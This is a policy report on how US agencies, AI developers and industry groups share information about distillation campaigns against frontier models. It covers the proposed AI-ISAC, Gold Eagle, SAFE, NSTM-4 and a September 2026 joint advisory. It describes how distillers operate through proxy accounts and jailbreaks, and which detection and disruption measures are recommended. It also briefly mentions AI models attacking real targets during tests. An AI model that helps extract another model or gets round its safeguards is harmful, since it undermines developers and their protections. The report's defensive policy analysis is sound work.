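In July 2025 the White House proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI. There was no public sign of one by early December 2026. Agencies, companies and researchers have set up or proposed other bodies that could do some of the center's work, though only one of these proposals is mainly about distillation.

### What the Action Plan asked for

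The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommends, among many other measures, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would create it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for national security risks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The center would help circulate "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among the country's critical infrastructure sectors, according to the plan's text as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

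That wording does not mention distillation, but Bloomberg's April 2026 report on the Frontier Model Forum said the center was meant partly to deal with it. Bloomberg may be right about what officials intended, since "AI-security threat information" could easily include extraction campaigns. But the rest of the wording suggests a different audience, such as water companies, which can do nothing with a list of accounts used to distill Claude.

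The recommendation's place in the plan also suggests that it was meant for threats other than distillation. It appears in a passage on helping infrastructure operators protect their own AI systems from hackers, and the plan has a separate heading for protecting commercial AI innovations. The plan does mention stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", which fits distillation, but that phrase introduces the part on diplomacy and export controls.

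AI is not a critical infrastructure sector, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to make AI a sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and make an AI-ISAC more like other ISACs, with AI developers as its natural members instead of one group among banks and power companies.

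### What has happened to the proposal

The last detailed public account dates from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, spoke at an industry conference in Washington. He told reporters that the center was the subject of a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, meaning that officials were still circulating a draft with several options and had not chosen one. He said he knew of no timeline and that the most important thing was to find the right balance between government and industry leadership.

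Andersen also said that the government wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". The large developers already had such a group in the Forum, whose members had signed their agreement four months before the Action Plan came out. Andersen seems to have had such arrangements in mind, because Nextgov reports him saying that the government did not want to duplicate what private companies might already be doing.

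There has been no public sign since then that the memo was approved. The three offices that were supposed to create the center have had other problems. By May, CISA had lost many of its staff and had a secondary role in the government's response to AI models that can hack, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). One anonymous industry source told Axios that the cuts made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, which is the problem an AI-ISAC was supposed to solve.

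In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

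The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lost his job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him, and that senators had just questioned the nominee to lead CISA about further proposed cuts. CAISI's future depends partly on Congress. In June the House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363, which would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" with the same initials. Under the House Science Committee's text (2026), the center would support the exchange of information between private bodies and federal agencies about AI risks, including risks to economic security. Distillation would fit that description better than it fits the Action Plan's.

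The White House may also be moving towards something other than an ISAC. On 12 November, the task force discussed a national standard for how developers should report safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If one scheme covers both, developers may become more careful about what they share, as the Forum has warned.

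### A private body with the same name

An organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. A group at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private association of information-sharing organisations, launched it in October 2025 with a free webinar. The group announced the launch in its own press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025).

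This private group is not the government's center, which Andersen was still describing as a memo awaiting a decision more than three months later. The two are easy to confuse because the group's address is at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, both webinar speakers used to work for Homeland Security, and its release describes public and private infrastructure operators working together. The release names no AI developer as a member and does not mention distillation. The group may be useful to companies that want general warnings about AI threats, but there is no evidence that it receives information about extraction campaigns.

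### Using the channels that exist

The main objection to a new center comes from IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry. It argues that AI is just one tool an attacker may use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or malware, because a center's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. Sector centers also know their members' systems, so a hospital may get better advice about an AI-written phishing email from the health sector's center than from AI specialists.

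IT-ISAC adds that the government can already share whatever it knows about AI threats. Agencies have trusted procedures for giving sensitive intelligence to the existing centers, which exchange warnings through a national council. IT-ISAC's members discuss AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. It argues that if officials are withholding information, a new organisation will not make them release it.

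IT-ISAC has an interest in the question, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention. Its comparison with phishing applies only to attacks made with AI. In an extraction campaign the AI model is the target, and the distiller's tools are ordinary subscriptions and payment cards. Few members of a general technology center have a model worth distilling. Its point about procedures is much stronger, because a small group of developers could use IT-ISAC's staff and secure systems before the Department of Homeland Security finishes a memo.

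In January 2025, before the Action Plan, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments. CISA based the playbook on two exercises in 2024 with more than 150 participants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, the playbook covers information including suspicious behaviour and malicious activity aimed at AI systems, and companies can mark their reports with Traffic Light Protocol labels.

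A report on an extraction campaign seems to qualify. However, the playbook excludes AI safety, meaning risks to life, health, property or the environment, while the Forum treats distillation as a safety problem. A developer might therefore have to describe the same campaign as a security matter to CISA and as a safety matter to the Forum, which is awkward but manageable. The loss of CISA's experienced staff is a bigger obstacle, because reporting to CISA is of little use if nobody there has time to compare reports from different companies.

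Building on the Forum avoids that dependence. Its members hold much of the evidence about distillers and have already spent a year negotiating what they may share. A new center would have to repeat that work before receiving its first report. The government and the Forum could simply agree on a point of contact for each side. However, xAI, the routers and most smaller developers are not members, and the members would decide what the government and everyone else see.

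### Gold Eagle and SAFE

While the AI-ISAC memo circulated, the government created a different body for sharing AI-related information. Trump ordered it in June 2026, and about six weeks later, on 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and companies take part voluntarily.

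New AI models find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several companies may waste effort on the same flaw. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks that each flaw is real and removes duplicates. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first, according to a White House official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The software's makers learn of the flaws through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used.

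Gold Eagle shows that the administration can set up a sharing body quickly when it considers the matter urgent. Gold Eagle also has a system for recognising when reports from different companies concern the same thing, which the developers lack. Adding extraction campaigns to its work might therefore be quicker than opening another center.

Most of what developers know about distillers would not suit Gold Eagle, because it does not concern software flaws. Customers who install a software maker's fix are safe from that flaw, but when a developer bans an account, the proxy network replaces it. The trick with encrypted reasoning that OpenAI caught in July is a rare exception that would suit Gold Eagle fairly well, since each developer could repair its own model.

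The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that the chipmaker Nvidia brought together, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had attacked real targets during tests. Under the draft principles listed in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify any organisation affected, and analyse the causes together without assigning blame. No single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might then publish tests and detection rules that anyone could use.

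Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that ordinary disclosure systems do not work for AI agents, because their failures are often behavioural, with no signature to match and no patch to issue. Much the same is true of extraction campaigns. Krell expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, since nobody publishes failed attempts. A developer that stops an extraction campaign after an hour has this kind of information, and other developers would like to know how it detected the campaign.

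SAFE would be a good place to publish a detection rule for a known extraction method, but not account details, because a community that invites the whole AI industry cannot easily keep information from distillers. Distillation also fits the draft poorly, because the draft is about AI systems that go wrong, and a model that answers a distiller's coding questions is working normally.

### Secret intelligence and common standards

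Both remaining proposals would give government a larger role. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a standing center where government and frontier developers combine what they know about threats, including classified intelligence. Officials call this a fusion center.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) starts from a dispute over two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic said the cause was a narrow jailbreak and disputed the decision. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the process a "pickup game", in which both sides made up rules as they went along because they had no shared facts.

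Hersman expects the next crisis to involve biology, where sharing information is harder. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. Biological misuse is rare, much of what governments know about it is highly classified, and they have no established channel to AI developers. A developer may therefore know that its model can help with dangerous work without knowing which hostile groups are looking for that help. Hersman cites related ideas from several think tanks, including a single "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks.

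Part of Hersman's argument also applies to distillation, though she writes mainly about other issues. A developer can see the prompts an account sends, and an intelligence agency may know who controls the company behind the account. Combining this information would help most with attribution. It would help much less with blocking accounts that last only a few hours, because officials have to clear classified information before releasing it, and only a few people at each company could read it.

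The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes almost the opposite approach, proposing common standards for as many companies as possible. Its Distillation Defense Framework would come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The framework would set minimum standards for controlling access, detecting campaigns, preventing extraction and responding to it, and would be updated regularly. It would also create confidential channels for sharing indicators, which IAPS says companies now share only ad hoc.

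This is the only proposal designed for distillation, and it would help companies that the others leave out. IAPS expects it to mainly benefit smaller model providers, cloud platforms and routers, which often lack the expertise to build their own defences. Better defences at these companies would also protect large developers, since distillers can reach a model such as Claude through a router with weak defences. A standard could, for instance, call for routers to keep enough records to identify a customer who spreads requests over several hosts.

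Even with a framework, somebody would still have to receive the indicators and compare them. IAPS recommends only that NIST "explore" the idea, and does not say who would run the channels. It also does not expect better detection to be enough, because distillers lose little when a developer catches them. Its first two recommendations are trade restrictions and sanctions. A voluntary standard would work only on routers and platforms that care about their reputation, because the proxy networks that profit from extraction would ignore it.

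### How the designs differ

The table compares these bodies on four points. It includes ANCHOR-CI, a new Homeland Security forum for infrastructure operators, because an official AI center might have to work alongside it.

| Body | Who takes part | Main subject | Government's role | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI-ISAC | Undecided, but the plan refers to critical infrastructure sectors | AI security threats of any kind | Homeland Security leads | Undecided |
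| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | All cyber threats, including attacks made with AI | Outside, with channels to agencies | The 2015 Act for cyber threat information |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large companies | Attacks on models and dangerous capabilities | Outside | Members' agreement, and the 2015 Act where it applies |
| Fusion center | Agencies and frontier developers | Misuse of AI by hostile actors | Inside, with secret intelligence | Unsettled |
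| NIST framework | Developers, cloud platforms and routers | Distillation | NIST leads | Unspecified |
| SAFE | Organisations across the AI industry | Security incidents and near misses | None in the draft principles | Existing law only |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, open-source projects and infrastructure operators | Software flaws that AI finds | Runs it | The 2015 Act |
| ANCHOR-CI | Infrastructure owners and operators | Threats to infrastructure | Runs it | Lacks its predecessor's protections |

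Who benefits from an AI-ISAC depends on which threats it covers. When criminals use an AI model to write malware, the developer may hold the evidence and a bank may be the victim. Cybersecurity Dive expected that, under the AI-ISAC, developers would brief the government on threats such as phishing and autonomous malware, and agencies would alert businesses. Developers mostly supply information in such a center. In an extraction campaign, however, they are the victims, and they need information from one another and from the companies that carry the traffic.

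One center could handle both security threats and extraction campaigns, but they concern different members. Thousands of banks and utilities should hear about new malware, but perhaps twenty companies can use a distiller's payment details. An official AI-ISAC would therefore need a small closed group for extraction, much like the one the largest banks have inside FS-ISAC. It would also have to tell developers who else belongs, because a developer could hardly send customers' details to a group whose members it does not know. The White House declined to name Gold Eagle's participants, which is tolerable for sharing software flaws because the software's maker has to hear about them anyway.

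The hardest choice is whether the center should include government, and the June dispute supports both sides. Hersman concludes from it that officials and developers need regular contact before a crisis. A developer might conclude that government should stay out, because if it reported that distillers had copied a dangerous skill from its newest model, the participating agencies could respond by restricting the model. Gold notes that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. A government promise not to use shared reports in such decisions would reduce this fear, but officials would find it hard to ignore a report like that once they had read it.

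A developer-run group that decides case by case what to pass on to government agencies, as FS-ISAC's members do, avoids most of these problems. However, the agencies see less and may miss a connection that only they could have made. That tradeoff seems acceptable for routine account data but may not be for a campaign with signs that a state is directing it, so some regular contact with the agencies would be useful even if the exchange itself stays private.

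Legal protection for sharing information is weak almost everywhere. Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006, and companies could discuss threats with officials through it until the department abolished it in 2025. The department set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in mid-2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes an advisory framework with four types of council and an initial term of two years. Andersen had said in February that the replacement would let CISA convene working groups on particular topics, which could conceivably include AI.

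Homeland Security's filing for the new body, ANCHOR-CI, omits the legal protections that companies valued most in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Those protections let executives talk about incidents in a group without exposing themselves to antitrust or regulatory action. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that company leaders had relied on them to discuss their weaknesses candidly. AI developers would have even more reason to be cautious, since everyone else in their working group might be a direct competitor.

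CNAS (2026) argued in March that the administration's approach to AI risks, including the AI-ISAC, relies heavily on voluntary cooperation that the 2015 Act makes possible. In July, industry groups told House leaders that the administration itself had said Gold Eagle depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network. Congress had extended the Act only until 11 December, and although Homeland Security can open a center with a memo, it cannot renew the law.

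## What governments know and what they tell companies

The reason to include government in a sharing scheme is that intelligence agencies may know things about distillers that developers cannot find out themselves. In April 2026 the White House promised to pass such information to US companies. In September three agencies published a detailed accusation against six Chinese developers, which is the best public evidence so far of what the government knows. Its general claim is plausible, but several of its details are wrong or hard to interpret.

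### What each side can see

A developer can see the prompts sent to its model, but when they come through a proxy network, the developer rarely knows who hired the reseller or what that customer did with the answers.

The NSA collects foreign communications, and the FBI can use court orders to get bank and server records in the United States. Either might learn that a laboratory has hired a particular reseller, or that its engineers are discussing which answers to train on. But the agencies do not routinely see the prompts, which are on the servers of the developer or the cloud platform.

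| Question | What a company may have | What an agency may have |
|---|---|---|
| What did the distiller want? | The prompts and answers | Internal plans |
| Who controls the proxy network? | Payment cards, accounts, network addresses | Ownership records, messages between the reseller and its client |
| What happened to the answers? | Similarities between its model and the distiller's | Documents or messages from inside the laboratory |
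| Did a government know or help? | Almost nothing | Officials' communications with the laboratory |
| Is the campaign still running? | Live traffic | Mostly older information |

Suppose Anthropic notices 400 accounts that all ask for help with the same kind of programming task, while the FBI knows that a reseller in Shenzhen works for a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic can't connect its accounts to the laboratory, and the FBI can't tell which American model the reseller is buying. If the FBI gives Anthropic the reseller's card number, Anthropic can search for it and find that the reseller paid for 350 of the accounts. Both then know that the laboratory's reseller is buying access to Anthropic's model.

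### Getting secret information to a company

The secret part of an intelligence report is often how the agency learned a fact, not the fact itself. Suppose the NSA is reading a reseller's messages and learns that the reseller will open 5,000 accounts next week. If Anthropic closes all 5,000 on the first day, the reseller will wonder how Anthropic knew and may change the way it communicates. The NSA might reasonably decide not to tell Anthropic, because stopping this campaign could prevent it from learning about later ones.

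To reduce this risk, agencies have a standard practice of writing a report in two parts, separated by a "tear line". The part above the line contains the details of the source, and the part below is a version for readers with lower clearance or none. In an extraction case, the lower part might contain only a few card numbers and dates. The recipient can search for these but can't judge how reliable the information is.

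An agency could also suggest that a developer look again at certain accounts, without explaining why. This works fairly well for extraction campaigns, because the developer already has the traffic records and may find enough in them to justify a ban. The ban would rest on evidence the developer can check, and the distiller would learn less about the agency's source. However, a developer that receives a hint from the FBI may examine the evidence less critically and ban accounts it would otherwise have cleared.

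Governments can share classified information with a company by giving some of its staff security clearances, which President Obama's 2015 order on information-sharing organisations anticipated. The background checks can take months. Applicants normally have to be US citizens, which excludes many people at AI companies, and staff with clearances can't repeat what they read to uncleared colleagues who maintain the company's detection systems. A classified briefing can still help a chief executive decide whether to spend more on defences.

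### Why companies hold back

A company that reports a campaign loses control over what officials do with the report. Developers have had reason to worry about this since June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models during a dispute. Cloud platforms also have to consider sanctions. If the government sanctions a Chinese laboratory, US cloud providers and routers must screen their customers for that laboratory and its affiliates. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, calls the likely burden meaningful and treats the industry's objections as legitimate. A platform that reports suspicious traffic may therefore help bring about its own duty to screen customers, and could face penalties if it later overlooks one of the laboratory's resellers.

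Reports can also lead to retaliation. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has little to lose there, but Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services in the country through local partners. Customers in other countries may object to reports too. A German bank might accept OpenAI screening its queries for signs of distillation but not want those queries to reach the NSA.

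A company can reduce some of these risks by reporting a prompt template and a payment card instead of whole conversations. A binding limit on how agencies may use a report would reassure companies more, but agencies have reason to resist one because they can't know in advance what they will learn from a report.

### The White House memorandum of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a National Security and Technology Memorandum, NSTM-4, titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". He addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memorandum the first major US response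 to the developers' complaints.

Kratsios wrote that the government had information that foreign entities, based mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns using proxy accounts and jailbreaks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he said that distilled products could be far cheaper than American ones and seem to match them "on select benchmarks". He also said that distillers could remove a model's security protocols and undo the mechanisms that keep it "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Preserving those mechanisms is more a political aim of the administration than a security concern.

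Just Security quotes four commitments from the memorandum. The administration will:

- tell US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and the actors involved;
- help companies coordinate better with one another against these attacks;
- work with industry on best practices for identifying distillation, limiting it and repairing the damage;
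- explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable.

The promise to tell companies about the actors is the most valuable, because developers find attribution hardest. It is also the most difficult to keep, because this information is the most likely to come from secret sources. Kratsios's office collects no intelligence, so the promise depends on the NSA, the FBI and others agreeing to release what they have. The commitment to help companies coordinate is limited by antitrust law, which a memorandum cannot change.

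Critics have concentrated on the memorandum's weak language about accountability. Lawfare dismissed it as "governmental fist-shaking" that would not frighten Chinese laboratories. IAPS wanted specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, by contrast, objected that the memorandum escalates technology controls and reflects American unease about China's open models. None of these criticisms is an argument against the promise to share information, which could help developers even if it deterred nobody.

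Little public evidence shows how far the administration has kept that promise. In June Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and described its system for evading restrictions, according to CyberScoop. To act on this, a developer would have needed to know how to find Moonshot's accounts, and officials may have given the companies such details in private. The next substantial public document came in September.

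### The joint advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on 8 September. They acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accuse six Chinese companies of using it maliciously to extract "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The table gives some of the details.

| Company | Period | Some of the models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
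|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Improving its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Improving Step 4's coding and agentic skills |
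| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

This goes well beyond what Anthropic published in February, which covered only three of these companies. A developer could not easily collect this information alone, since it covers several developers' models and connects them to particular Chinese products.

Much of the advisory is practical. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies tell developers to look for accounts that run without the idle periods of a human user, and to verify customers' identities more strictly. They suggest sending suspected distillers to a weaker model, or giving them correct answers with inconsistent reasoning, which makes the answers worse training material. They also recommend differential privacy, which here means adding controlled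 random noise to a model's outputs. More noise makes copying harder but the model less useful to honest customers, so the agencies advise combining noise with other defences.

The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (routers and resellers that pass requests on) to compare what they see. According to Help Net Security, they could share network addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* says infrastructure providers should take part too. Neither account mentions sharing payment details. In their summary, the agencies ask for sharing "across the AI ecosystem" but don't name anyone to receive and compare the data.

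A public advisory spreads quickly, but not always to people who can use it. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed the agencies' advisory to American water utilities within two days. WaterISAC's analyst acknowledged that it was outside the sector's usual concerns and suggested that utilities ask their AI vendors how they detect account abuse. The advisory also revealed to the six accused companies which of their habits the agencies had noticed.

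### Errors in the advisory

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models' release dates provide a rough check on this claim. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out even later. DeepSeek used the names R1 and V3 for a series of updated models, so the agencies might have meant a later version.

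| DeepSeek model | Release | Models on the agencies' list that were already out |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | No further ones |
| V3, first update | March 2025 | Also Claude 3.7 |
| R1, update | May 2025 | Also the Gemini 2.5 previews and, by a few days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Also Grok 4 and, by about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
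| V3.2 | December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never released models with those names. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.)

GPT-5 could have helped to train V3.2, and just possibly the last stages of V3.1, but not either version of R1. Later versions therefore explain part of the claim but not the dates, because DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. Most likely the agencies dated the end of the campaign several months too early and combined what DeepSeek did for several models into one list.

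The entry for MiniMax has a similar flaw. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax supposedly distilled for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. M2.1, an update released in December, would fit the timeline. The agencies seem to use a product's name for the whole family of models, which is confusing in a formal accusation.

Moonshot's list has other oddities. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It includes GPT-3, although OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in early 2024, long before the campaign that the agencies describe. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI published it for anyone to download under a permissive licence, and it shows its full reasoning. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on the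 answers without any fraudulent accounts. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, that would be authorised distillation.

One possible explanation is that the lists came from a distiller's own software or purchase records. A program that routes requests would list every model it could call, including open ones, under whatever names its programmers had chosen. If this guess is right, a model's presence on the list shows that the company had access to it, but not that its answers ended up in a particular product. OpenAI and Google probably didn't check the lists before publication, since their staff would have spotted the mistakes at once. The agencies could easily have begun the closer cooperation they recommend by showing the developers a draft.

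### What the agencies infer

The mistakes do little to weaken the main accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described campaigns by some of the same companies and given more specific figures, so the agencies' vague "billions of tokens" adds little to what outsiders know about the volume.

The two sets of claims may also not be independent. If the FBI based its advisory on findings Anthropic gave it, the government has repeated Anthropic's claim instead of confirming it. Some details, such as MiniMax's attempt to trick Claude Code, could have come from a developer's logs. The agencies also state that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, which OpenAI could not have seen from its own servers. Intelligence could add the most to claims like this one, but the agencies do not say how they know it.

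The advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Just Security had noted in the spring, while arguing for a tough response, that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory, and the advisory does not settle that question.

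The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The price of the data was probably a small part of what it omits. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its Sonnet models in 2025, so a billion tokens cost $15,000 at list price, and even 100 billion would have cost $1.5 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent building the models that DeepSeek copied.

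The agencies also say that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, so if the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. Awareness is also a weak charge, because by September 2026 any Chinese official who read the news knew about the allegations. The claim would matter much more if it meant officials knew in 2024. CyberScoop describes a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. That is a stronger claim than awareness and would need its own evidence.

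A developer can act on the advisory's detection advice without settling any of this, because it can test a suggested indicator on its own traffic. A sanctions official or a judge would need much more than the advisory provides.

### The replies from China

Four of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment to AFP and that AFP could not immediately reach StepFun. Neither report contains a reply from MiniMax.

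The Chinese government answered on 9 September. The Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness but said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

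The complaint about evidence is largely fair, at least for the claims about what happened inside the Chinese companies. The argument that everyone distills is weaker, because the agencies had conceded that the technique is legitimate. They object to fraudulent accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use, which the ministry's reported statement doesn't address.

The ministry's charge of double standards has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims and accuse no American company. That makes the policy look selective, though it has no bearing on whether the six Chinese companies did what the agencies say.

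### How a company can report a campaign

A US developer can report an extraction campaign to the government through several channels, but none was designed for the purpose. CISA is the most natural place to start because it could combine reports from several developers and pass on the result. In its AI playbook of January 2025, it invites companies to voluntarily report malicious activity against AI systems. Nick Andersen, who was CISA's acting director by September, urged AI companies to take immediate steps against distillation, but the agency has fewer people than before to read their reports.

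The FBI takes reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center and its field offices. In their October advisory on Chinese hacking, the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK printed the standard request for the time and location of the incident, the number of people affected and the type of equipment used. Those questions suit a break-in at a hospital, but a developer would struggle to give a location for 20,000 accounts behind a proxy network, or to say how many people are affected when somebody copies a model. The FBI's advantage is that it can investigate a reseller's American bank accounts or servers.

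The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, in the part of the agency that works with private companies. Of the three agencies, the NSA is probably the best placed to compare a developer's findings with foreign intelligence, but it is also the one a developer's foreign customers would least like it to work with. No public account gives the number of extraction reports any of the three has received, or describes what a developer got back after sending one.

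### The assessments that Congress may require

A House bill, H.R. 8283, would require the executive branch to investigate extraction campaigns regularly. The Next Web and Just Security call it the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, but it is also called the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security wrote in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defense authorization bill, in which case both chambers would still have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

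Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the executive branch would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks on US frontier models, and which had supplied the networks of fraudulent accounts. It would identify the countries these entities worked from, any material help they received from a government of concern, and their methods. It would also assess the economic and security damage, the available ways to detect attacks, and the help the government was giving victims. It would report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

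That timetable is suitable for attributing attacks but far too slow for blocking them. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due at the end of June, long after the distillers had abandoned the accounts it described. The assessment could still settle some questions the September advisory left open, because the bill requires findings about the role of distillation in each laboratory's work. Officials would have to publish a list of the attackers, and could then restrict exports to them or, if the president chose, freeze their property. Just Security notes that sanctions decisions often rest on classified evidence, and expects regular reports to make some of the reasoning public.

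The bill also provides for a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to report to the government. NSTM-4 neglects such reporting, since Kratsios mostly promised that the government would share information with companies. Just Security presumes that the channel would work both ways in practice, though the text it describes provides only for reports from companies. A public list would also make it harder to keep the reports confidential, because a developer's evidence might put a Chinese company on the list, and that company could probably guess who had supplied it.

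### What allied governments do

There is little public evidence that allied governments share information about extraction campaigns. The day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. H.R. 8283 would require a strategy for working with allies to detect and prevent extraction campaigns.

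The September advisory calls for sharing with allied nations, but only American agencies signed it. Agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain signed the October advisory on Chinese hacking alongside American agencies. The hacking had victims around the world, whereas the September advisory names only American models as targets, so the allies had less reason to sign the September one. Some may also have doubted the evidence or wanted to avoid a quarrel with China over American companies' products.

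Allies could still help a lot, because proxy networks use servers and companies outside both China and the United States, and police there can get records that the FBI can't demand directly. But an allied government would first need to know which servers to look at, and much of that information is in American developers' logs.

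## Antitrust limits on sharing among competitors

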